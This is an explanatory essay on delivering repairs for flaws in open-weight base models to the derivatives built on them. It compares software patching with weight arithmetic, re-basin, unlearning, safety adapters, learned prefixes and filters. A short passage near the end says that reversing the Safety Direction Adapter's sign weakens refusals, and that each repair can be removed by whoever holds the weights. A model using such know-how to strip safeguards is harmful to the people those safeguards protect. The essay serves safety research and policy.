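Once people have downloaded a complete set of weights, the publisher can no longer change or delete their copies. Withdrawing a model can therefore have little effect, as it did with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the company Runway released in 2022.

In December 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, which reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset. Developers had trained the Stable Diffusion models on parts of it. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, took it offline and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on the old version, and Thiel said the next step was to withdraw those models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images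 removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face that same week. People had downloaded it there more than 6 million times in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The model was still available on Civitai, another model-sharing site, along with hundreds of derivatives. Copies also returned to Hugging Face. In *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, the user ZXC172 describes one of them as an archive of the model that Runway had taken down, and it was still online in July 2026.

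The case shows that copies and derivatives outlast a withdrawal, but it is weaker evidence about inherited flaws. ABC News reported that Runway didn't cite the abuse images and described the removal as the planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. The images' effect on the models was also uncertain. According to the Stanford study, as quoted in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned*, a model might produce such material anyway by combining concepts of children and sex, although the images probably still had some influence. Finally, no one released a repaired version 1.5. Stability AI, which had paid for the original training, filtered the data for its later models, but these were separate models and did not benefit derivatives of version 1.5.

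Some users keep withdrawn models on purpose, and a warning that gives responsible developers time to replace a model also gives these users time to copy it. In May 2025 Civitai announced a ban on models designed to imitate real people, many of them made to produce pornography without those people's consent, and allowed a short period before removing them. Users organised an effort to save the models, and more than 5,000 soon reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

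In a joint report with the House select committee on China in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that a downloaded model can pass into other products under a new name, and that replacing its derivatives can take months. The investigation's best evidence for this comes from DoorDash, which was using 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 to run. The company said that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, while it could switch most other uses almost at once (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*).

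The committees' main concerns were security and dependence on China, not a repair to any particular base model. DoorDash estimated the time needed to replace one model with another, and rebuilding a fine-tune on a repaired version of the same base might be quicker or slower. Still, the wide range suggests that the difficulty depends heavily on how a company uses its model. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees also recommended an "AI bill of materials". In software, a bill of materials lists a product's components. A similar list for AI products would help the insurer find out whether it was using a derivative of W_old, but the insurer would still have to rebuild that derivative.

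Perplexity released R1 1776, an open, corrected version of DeepSeek-R1, but the release didn't change the copies of DeepSeek-R1 that other people had already downloaded. Perplexity also had to retrain the 70-billion-parameter distilled model separately.

### Software users miss patches too

The comparison so far has made software patching look more effective than it is. Four years after Apache fixed Log4Shell, many developers were still downloading vulnerable versions of Log4j. *Log4j in 2025* (2025), by Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, counted about 300 million downloads of Log4j that year, of which 13%, or about 39 million, contained Log4Shell. Across the ten countries listed in ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on*, the share ranged from 8% to 29%, with India the highest.

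Vulnerable versions fell from 40% of all Log4j downloads in 2022 to 13% in 2024, according to SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. The share was still 13% in 2025, so progress seems to have stalled. These figures show that many projects were still downloading versions with a famous vulnerability. They don't measure the share of running programs that attackers could exploit, because an automated build may download the same version many times.

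Log4j is not unusual. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that about 95% of the vulnerable components developers downloaded already had a safer version. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that 87% of organisations were running at least one service with a known exploitable vulnerability. A 2024 Synopsys analysis of more than 900 codebases found that 91% contained a component at least ten versions out of date.

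Developers can't patch some software just by changing a version number. A developer may have copied a library's code into a program, perhaps to avoid an outside dependency or to make small changes. The build tool no longer treats that code as a library, so it won't offer an update, and a scanner that looks for the library by name may miss it. A router or a factory machine may keep running its original software for years after the manufacturer stops issuing updates. Abandoned projects have nobody left to write a patch. Synopsys found open-source code with no new development for two years in 49% of the codebases it examined.

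Most late software updates, however, are late even though a fix already exists. A developer who is still downloading an old version of Log4j could switch to a safe one that has been available since December 2021, but the insurer has no safer version of its model to switch to until it makes one. Even if every company that used derivatives were prompt and careful, each would still have to rebuild and test its own model.

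### Derivatives as forks

A fully fine-tuned model is more like a fork than a program that depends on a library. A fork is a copy of a project's code that other developers change and maintain separately. Fixes to the original don't reach the fork automatically, and the more the two versions differ, the more work it takes to apply those fixes.

Cursor's editor is a fork of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, and its model Composer 2 is a derivative of Kimi K2.5. When Microsoft fixes a bug, Cursor's programmers can look up the changed lines and apply the same patch to their own code. A patch file includes a few unchanged lines around each change, which a tool uses to find the right place even if the code has moved. If Cursor has rewritten those lines, the tool reports a conflict, and a programmer can read both versions and decide how to combine them. openSUSE's maintainers did this kind of work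 when they adapted Apache's fix for an older version of Log4j. Even if a fork has changed too much for the patch to be useful, a programmer who understands the bug can write a new patch.

If Moonshot released a repaired Kimi K2.5 with the same layout, Cursor could subtract the old weights from the new ones to get an exact record of the repair. But its engineers couldn't tell from that record what the repair would do in Composer 2, where every weight may differ from the original. They could add the difference to Composer 2's weights, and this would never cause a merge conflict, even if the resulting model no longer worked.

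## Sending a repair to derivatives that already exist

The insurer may not have to rebuild its model to benefit from a repaired base. If the old and new bases have the same layout, subtracting one from the other isolates the repair:

R = W_new − W_old

The insurer can add this to its own model, D = W_old + Δ:

D + R = (W_old + Δ) + (W_new − W_old) = W_new + Δ

Adding the repair to the derivative therefore gives the same weights as adding the insurer's fine-tuning to the repaired base. The addition needs no training data and very little computing power.

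But the identity applies only to the weights and doesn't guarantee how the resulting model behaves. In the two-weight example, the repair is (−1.5, 0) and the insurer's model is (2.8, 0.6), so the sum is (1.3, 0.6). The insurer would get the same weights by loading its old adapter on the new base, which weakened the flaw but also spoiled the output on the insurer's own example. If the insurer then trains on that example until the output is back at 2.6, the weights become (2.26, 1.32), the same as when it rebuilt from the repaired base, and most of the flaw returns.

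In that model the repair lowers the flaw score by 1.5 in every derivative, because the score is a simple weighted sum. In a neural network, the effect depends on the derivative:

change in flaw score ≈ ∇f(D) · R

The publisher chose R for its effect on W_old, where the gradient was ∇f(W_old). The more fine-tuning has changed that gradient, the less the publisher's tests can predict R's effect on the derivative model.

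### When the addition should work

*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) points out that this kind of arithmetic is defined only for models that share a parameter space, so nobody can add a repair for Llama to a derivative of Qwen.

The old and new bases must also use their weights in much the same way. Researchers check this by testing mixtures of the two:

(1 − t)W_old + tW_new, for t between 0 and 1

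If every mixture performs about as well as the models at either end, the two are linearly connected.

In the earlier example of a small network with two hidden units, swapping the units left every output the same. But averaging the weights of the original and swapped versions makes both input weights zero, so the output is zero for every input.

A repair can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the publisher of the original network decides that its output for negative inputs is too high, and lowers the second unit's output weight from 5 to 4. An input of −1 then gives 4 instead of 5. In the swapped network, the second unit handles positive inputs and has an output weight of 2. Applying the same repair subtracts 1 from that weight, which halves the correct outputs for positive inputs, so an input of 3 gives 3 instead of 6. The flaw remains, since an input of −1 still gives 5.

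Derivatives rarely cause this problem, because fine-tuning doesn't normally reorder units. *Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* (2026) considers two models fine-tuned from the same weights on the same task, one in the ordinary way and the other to prepare it for storage at lower precision. It proves that the chance of their units ending up in mismatched orders is zero.

The new base is the greater risk. If the publisher repaired it by further training, W_new also started from W_old and is probably close to it. Repeating pretraining from random weights is the most thorough repair, but it is the hardest to pass on to derivatives by addition, because the units of W_new could be in any order.

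### Moving fine-tuning between versions

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried the addition on two versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion weights. They subtracted the pretrained Llama 3.0 from its assistant version, Llama 3.0 Instruct, and added the difference to the pretrained Llama 3.1. By the identity above, this is the same as updating Llama 3.0 Instruct with the difference between the two pretrained models. The scores are percentages:

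| Test | Llama 3.1, pretrained | Llama 3.0 Instruct | Sum | Official Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 81.1 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 19.3 | 28.8 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 21.9 | 31.5 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8 | 64.9 | 65.1 | 72.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4 | 76.6 | 83.3 | 80.5 |

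On GSM8K, the addition raised the new base's score from 56.6 to 79.8 without any training. The owner of an existing derivative would care more about the comparison with Llama 3.0 Instruct. The combined model kept nearly all of that model's skills and followed instructions better, but it lacked the official version's large gains in mathematics and general knowledge, which presumably came from Meta's newer post-training.

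A second experiment was closer to the insurer's position. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 16,700 Turkish examples, which raised its score on a Turkish knowledge test from 30.8 to 43.2. Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 27.7 on the same test, and adding the weight changes from the Turkish fine-tuning raised its score to 43.2 too. The same procedure raised the Malagasy score from 27.6 to 32.3. It did not improve the Sinhala score, because Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

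The addition did serious harm when the models were further apart. Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, treated them as successive versions, and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics problems. The fourth checkpoint, from halfway through the second stage of pretraining, scored 64.5 on GSM8K before any fine-tuning. Here is how it scored with fine-tuning borrowed from the other checkpoints:

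| Source of the fine-tuning | Score of the fourth checkpoint |
|---|---|
| First checkpoint, early in stage one | 27.5 |
| Second checkpoint, middle of stage one | 25.9 |
| Third checkpoint, end of stage one | 68.6 |
| Fifth checkpoint, end of stage two | 72.9 |
| Its own fine-tuning | 75.7 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the method works best when the two models are close together and linearly connected. The three earliest checkpoints gained much less from each other's fine-tuning than from their own, so the researchers suggest that the receiving model must also be fairly capable already.

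A developer who still has the training data can recover from a bad sum. After further fine-tuning, the model that had dropped to 27.5 reached 77.8, slightly better than the same checkpoint fine-tuned in the normal way. Models that started from a sum also tended to learn faster. An insurer with its data could therefore use the addition to rebuild its model with less training, but the two-weight example shows that the extra training may bring a flaw back.

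All of these tests measured skills. They show that W_new + Δ can still do what the fine-tuning taught, so the insurer's product might still work after the update. They don't show whether the update removes a flaw. Testing that would require finding a flaw that W_old had and W_new lacked, then measuring it in D before and after the addition. The sum also keeps everything in Δ, so if the insurer's fine-tuning made its model more sycophantic, R contains nothing designed to undo that.

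### Aligning models that are further apart

Re-basin methods try to make the addition work for models trained separately. They reorder one model's hidden units to match the other's, without changing what the model computes. In the two-unit example, a re-basin method would match the original's second unit to the swapped network's first. The repair is then applied to that first unit, where it lowers the correct weight from 5 to 4 and changes only the outputs for negative inputs.

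Large models make this harder because their attention layers divide units into groups called heads. Mixing units from different heads would change the layer's output. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, deal with this in stages:

1. Summarise each head by its singular values, the strengths that appear in a singular value decomposition. Reordering a head's units doesn't affect these, so they can be compared before anyone knows the right order.
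2. Pair each head in the old model with the most similar available head in the new one.
3. Within each pair, reorder the units so that their weights match as closely as possible.
4. Apply the same reordering to Δ, and add the result to the new base.

The method also adjusts the connections that carry information around each layer, so that this information is in the same order as the layer's output when the two are combined. None of this requires training data. The matching depends only on the two base models, so a publisher could compute it once and share it with the owners of every derivative.

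Rinaldi and colleagues tested the method on two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which had the same layout but different pretraining data. These are the new version's accuracies in per cent:

| Task | New base alone | Plain addition | Addition after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 49.0 | 41.4 | 54.0 |
| House numbers | 46.0 | 24.0 | 49.6 |
| Traffic signs | 43.4 | 38.0 | 44.5 |

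Alignment turned clear losses into small gains, but very little of the old model's skill transferred to the new base. The old model had scored above 95% on all three tasks after fine-tuning. Using ten labelled images per category to adjust the strength of the addition in each layer raised the gain on house numbers from 3.6 points to 10.5, but the resulting model was still much worse than one fine-tuned in the normal way. A repair would have to transfer much more completely than these skills did to be worth sending this way.

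Re-basin can't help if the publisher changes the size of the model's layers. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) says that matching weights directly no longer preserves what an update does in that case, so it tries to reproduce the update's effect on the model's activations instead.

### Repairs that researchers have moved to derivatives

A few studies have tested repairs, and *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) gives the most direct evidence on an inherited flaw. It trained a set of weights to reduce stereotyping in pretrained Llama and Mistral models, then loaded the same weights into the assistant versions of those models. The assistants also became much less biased, with only a small loss in language quality and almost none in performance on other tasks. The paper concludes that pretraining had already established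 the bias, and that repairing a base model once could save the work of repairing each derivative.

The insurer would hope for this, but the evidence covers only one kind of flaw and only derivatives made by the base models' own publishers. The same researchers also expect models fine-tuned from an unbiased base to be essentially unbiased, which conflicts with what Steed and colleagues found for classifiers.

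McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, designed an unlearning method, K-FADE, whose result can be saved and added again later. Each step changes the weights by an amount proportional to

G⁻¹g

The direction g is the one that most quickly raises the model's error on the material to forget, and G measures how much changing each weight, or combination of weights, would disturb the model's answers on other material. If two weights matter equally for the material to forget, but changing the first disturbs other answers four times as much as an equal change to the second, the method changes the first weight a quarter as much.

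McKinney and colleagues used it to make Zephyr-7B, a derivative of Mistral 7B, forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.3% to 30.1%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its general knowledge score fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. The main drawback was that the model sometimes produced gibberish on subjects close to the forgotten ones, such as cell biology and genetics.

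The repair did not withstand further training. In most cases, the model regained nearly all of its performance on the biology questions after only 200 steps. K-FADE held up better than two rival methods when the new training text came from Wikipedia, but not when it came from harmless biology papers. This resembles the benign relearning described earlier.

However, the researchers could then add the saved repair to the fine-tuned model:

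fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

Adding the repair to an existing derivative (D + R) lowered accuracy on the biology questions again, even in models fine-tuned directly on the hazardous material. K-FADE's repair worked better than those from rival methods, but it restored only part of the original effect. Another short round of training could undo it again, so McKinney and colleagues recommend it only where the provider keeps control of the weights. For instance, a company that lets customers fine-tune models on its servers could add the repair after each customer's training.

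### The Safety Direction Adapter

These experiments used derivatives that researchers or the base models' publishers had made. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested a repair on models that other people had shared on Hugging Face, including models for programming, function calling and cybersecurity.

They extracted the repair once from each family's assistant model. In every layer, they found a direction v by subtracting average activations, as Jalal-Kamali did, this time for harmful and harmless prompts. The adapter then changes selected tables of weights:

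W → W + λv(vᵀW)

An earlier section used the same formula with a minus sign and λ equal to 1 to delete a behaviour. Here, the plus sign strengthens a behaviour. With λ at 0.2, as in the smaller models, the part of the layer's output along v becomes 20% larger. Computing the directions took one or two minutes on a single older graphics processor, and the same adapter worked with every derivative in the family.

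Han and Takahashi scored each model from 0 to 100 in four areas. These are the average changes in points after adding the adapter:

| Family | Models | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing help with cyberattacks | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
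| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

Safety improved in all four families, but the models also refused more harmless requests, and in the largest models the losses slightly outweighed the gains overall. These results are averages, and three of the eight Llama models got worse overall, including a programming model that lost 2.0 points. Another of the three, a general assistant, lost 1.8 points, but gained 0.5 when v was computed with more ordinary harmless prompts. No simple measurement of a derivative's weights or refusal direction predicted how much it would benefit, so each owner would have to test the result.

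The exact numbers may be unreliable, because three AI judges labelled the responses by majority vote and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. In some cases the label changed from unsafe to safe even though the two answers began almost identically.

On the Llama models, Han and Takahashi also tried an older method called RESTA, which comes closer to simply adding R. It subtracts a deliberately misaligned copy of the assistant from the assistant and adds half the difference to each derivative. RESTA increased refusals of harmful requests by less, 5.9 points, but made the models slightly more willing to accept harmless ones. The overall gain was the same, at 2.3 points.

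The adapter mostly addresses a different problem from the insurer's. In the smaller Llama family, the assistant model refused harmful requests fairly well, fine-tuning weakened this, and the adapter strengthened it again. When a flaw is inherited, the base has no good behaviour to copy. The results for Qwen3-1.7B are a little more encouraging, because its derivatives already refused harmful requests about as often as their base did, and the adapter made them refuse more often than the base. But it did this by amplifying an existing refusal mechanism.

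A publisher can instead train an adapter to teach better behaviour. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained two adapters on pretrained models. They trained the first on advice and stories that follow the written principles Anthropic uses for its Claude models, and the second on similar texts about careful work with no ethical content. They subtracted the second adapter from the first to cancel out what the two sets of texts had in common, such as their format, then added the difference to the assistant versions of the models without retraining.

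For Qwen3.5-4B, applying an adapter trained on the base model to the assistant increased the share of multi-turn attacks that the assistant resisted by about 30 percentage points. It also increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points and made the assistant worse at programming and using tools. Training directly on the assistant was not consistently better, which is good evidence that an adapter trained on a base model can still work on the publisher's own derivative of it. An operator can also adjust the adapter's strength while the model is running, for instance raising it only in conversations that look suspicious.

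### Learned prefixes

Some repairs change the derivative's input and leave its weights alone. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) propose that a vendor send customers a learned prefix between major releases. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. The prefix consists of 50 such lists placed in front of the user's text. Training adjusts the numbers in these lists directly while the model's weights stay fixed, so the lists don't correspond to real words. For Llama 2 7B, each list has 4,096 numbers, so the prefix adds about 205,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size.

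The vendor first trains the prefix to make the flawed model imitate a safer model's answers. It then trains the prefix on pairs of answers, one from each model, to make the flawed model prefer the safer answer. The vendor needs only text from the safer model, which can belong to a different model family.

On prompts likely to produce toxic text, the prefix reduced Llama 2's toxicity score by 69%, compared with 73% for a LoRA adapter about 200 times as large. The prefix slowed the model by 2.5% and the adapter by 24%, although a developer can avoid the second slowdown by merging the adapter into the model's weights. A written instruction to generate safe responses reduced toxicity much less. Scores on a general knowledge test changed only slightly.

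Prefixes are much harder to combine than software patches. Arif and colleagues trained one prefix against toxicity and another against gender bias. The toxicity prefix alone cut the toxic rate on difficult prompts from 100% to 43%. When they averaged the two prefixes, the rate went back to 100%. Using both in sequence, with the second trained to work alongside the first, gave a rate of 83%. Retraining a single prefix on both problems was the best compromise, at 58%. A vendor that discovers a second flaw may therefore have to rebuild its first repair.

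Arif and colleagues also trained each prefix on the model it was meant to fix. A prefix made for W_old might not work on the insurer's derivative, which may respond differently to the same numbers. A learned prefix may also weaken in long conversations, because it sits in the same place as written safety instructions. Lowet and Kurzeja found that such instructions lost their effect as more text separated them from a harmful request, until the model did worse than with no instructions at all.

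### Input and output filters

A filter is a separate program, often a small AI model, that checks requests before they reach the derivative or answers before they reach the user. It can block a message, replace it or make the derivative generate a new answer. One filter can serve derivatives with any layout or ancestry, and its maker can update it like an ordinary software library.

Even an accurate filter can block more good answers than bad ones when the flaw is rare. Suppose 1% of the insurer's answers are bad, and a filter catches 95% of the bad ones while wrongly blocking 1% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it blocks 95 of the 100 bad ones and 99 of the 9,900 good ones.

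Filters work well for flaws visible in the text, such as instructions for making a weapon, but sycophancy is harder to catch. "You're right, your policy does cover flood damage" is a good answer if the customer has corrected a mistake and a bad one if the model has given in to the customer. To tell the difference, the filter would have to read the policy and be better than the derivative at sticking to its terms.

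### Who installs a repair, and who can take it off

Every method in this section depends on somebody installing it, and the owner of a downloaded derivative may never hear that a repair exists. The methods differ in what happens to the flaw and in how easily the person running the model can reverse the repair:

| Method | Who installs it | Effect on the flaw | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
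| Adding R, with or without re-basin | The derivative's owner or its host | May remove it, but needs testing in each derivative | Subtract R or restore the old file |
| K-FADE | The host, after each round of fine-tuning | Suppresses it until further training | Subtract the update or train briefly |
| Safety Direction Adapter | Whoever deploys the derivative | Counteracts it by strengthening refusals | Unload the adapter |
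| Learned prefix | Whoever prepares the model's input | Masks it | Leave out the prefix |
| Filter | Whoever runs the service | Masks it, as the model still produces bad answers | Run the model without the filter |

Anyone who has the derivative's weights, including the insurer, can reverse all of these, but the insurer's customers can't because they only send messages to its service. Someone who wants the flaw could even use the Safety Direction Adapter to weaken refusals by changing the sign of λ. Han and Takahashi plan to restrict access to their adapters for this reason.

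A company that hosts its customers' fine-tuned models is in the best position to deliver a repair, since it could add R to thousands of derivatives without waiting for their owners. But it may never have tested those models on the tasks customers use them for, and adding R could break some of them even if others keep working.
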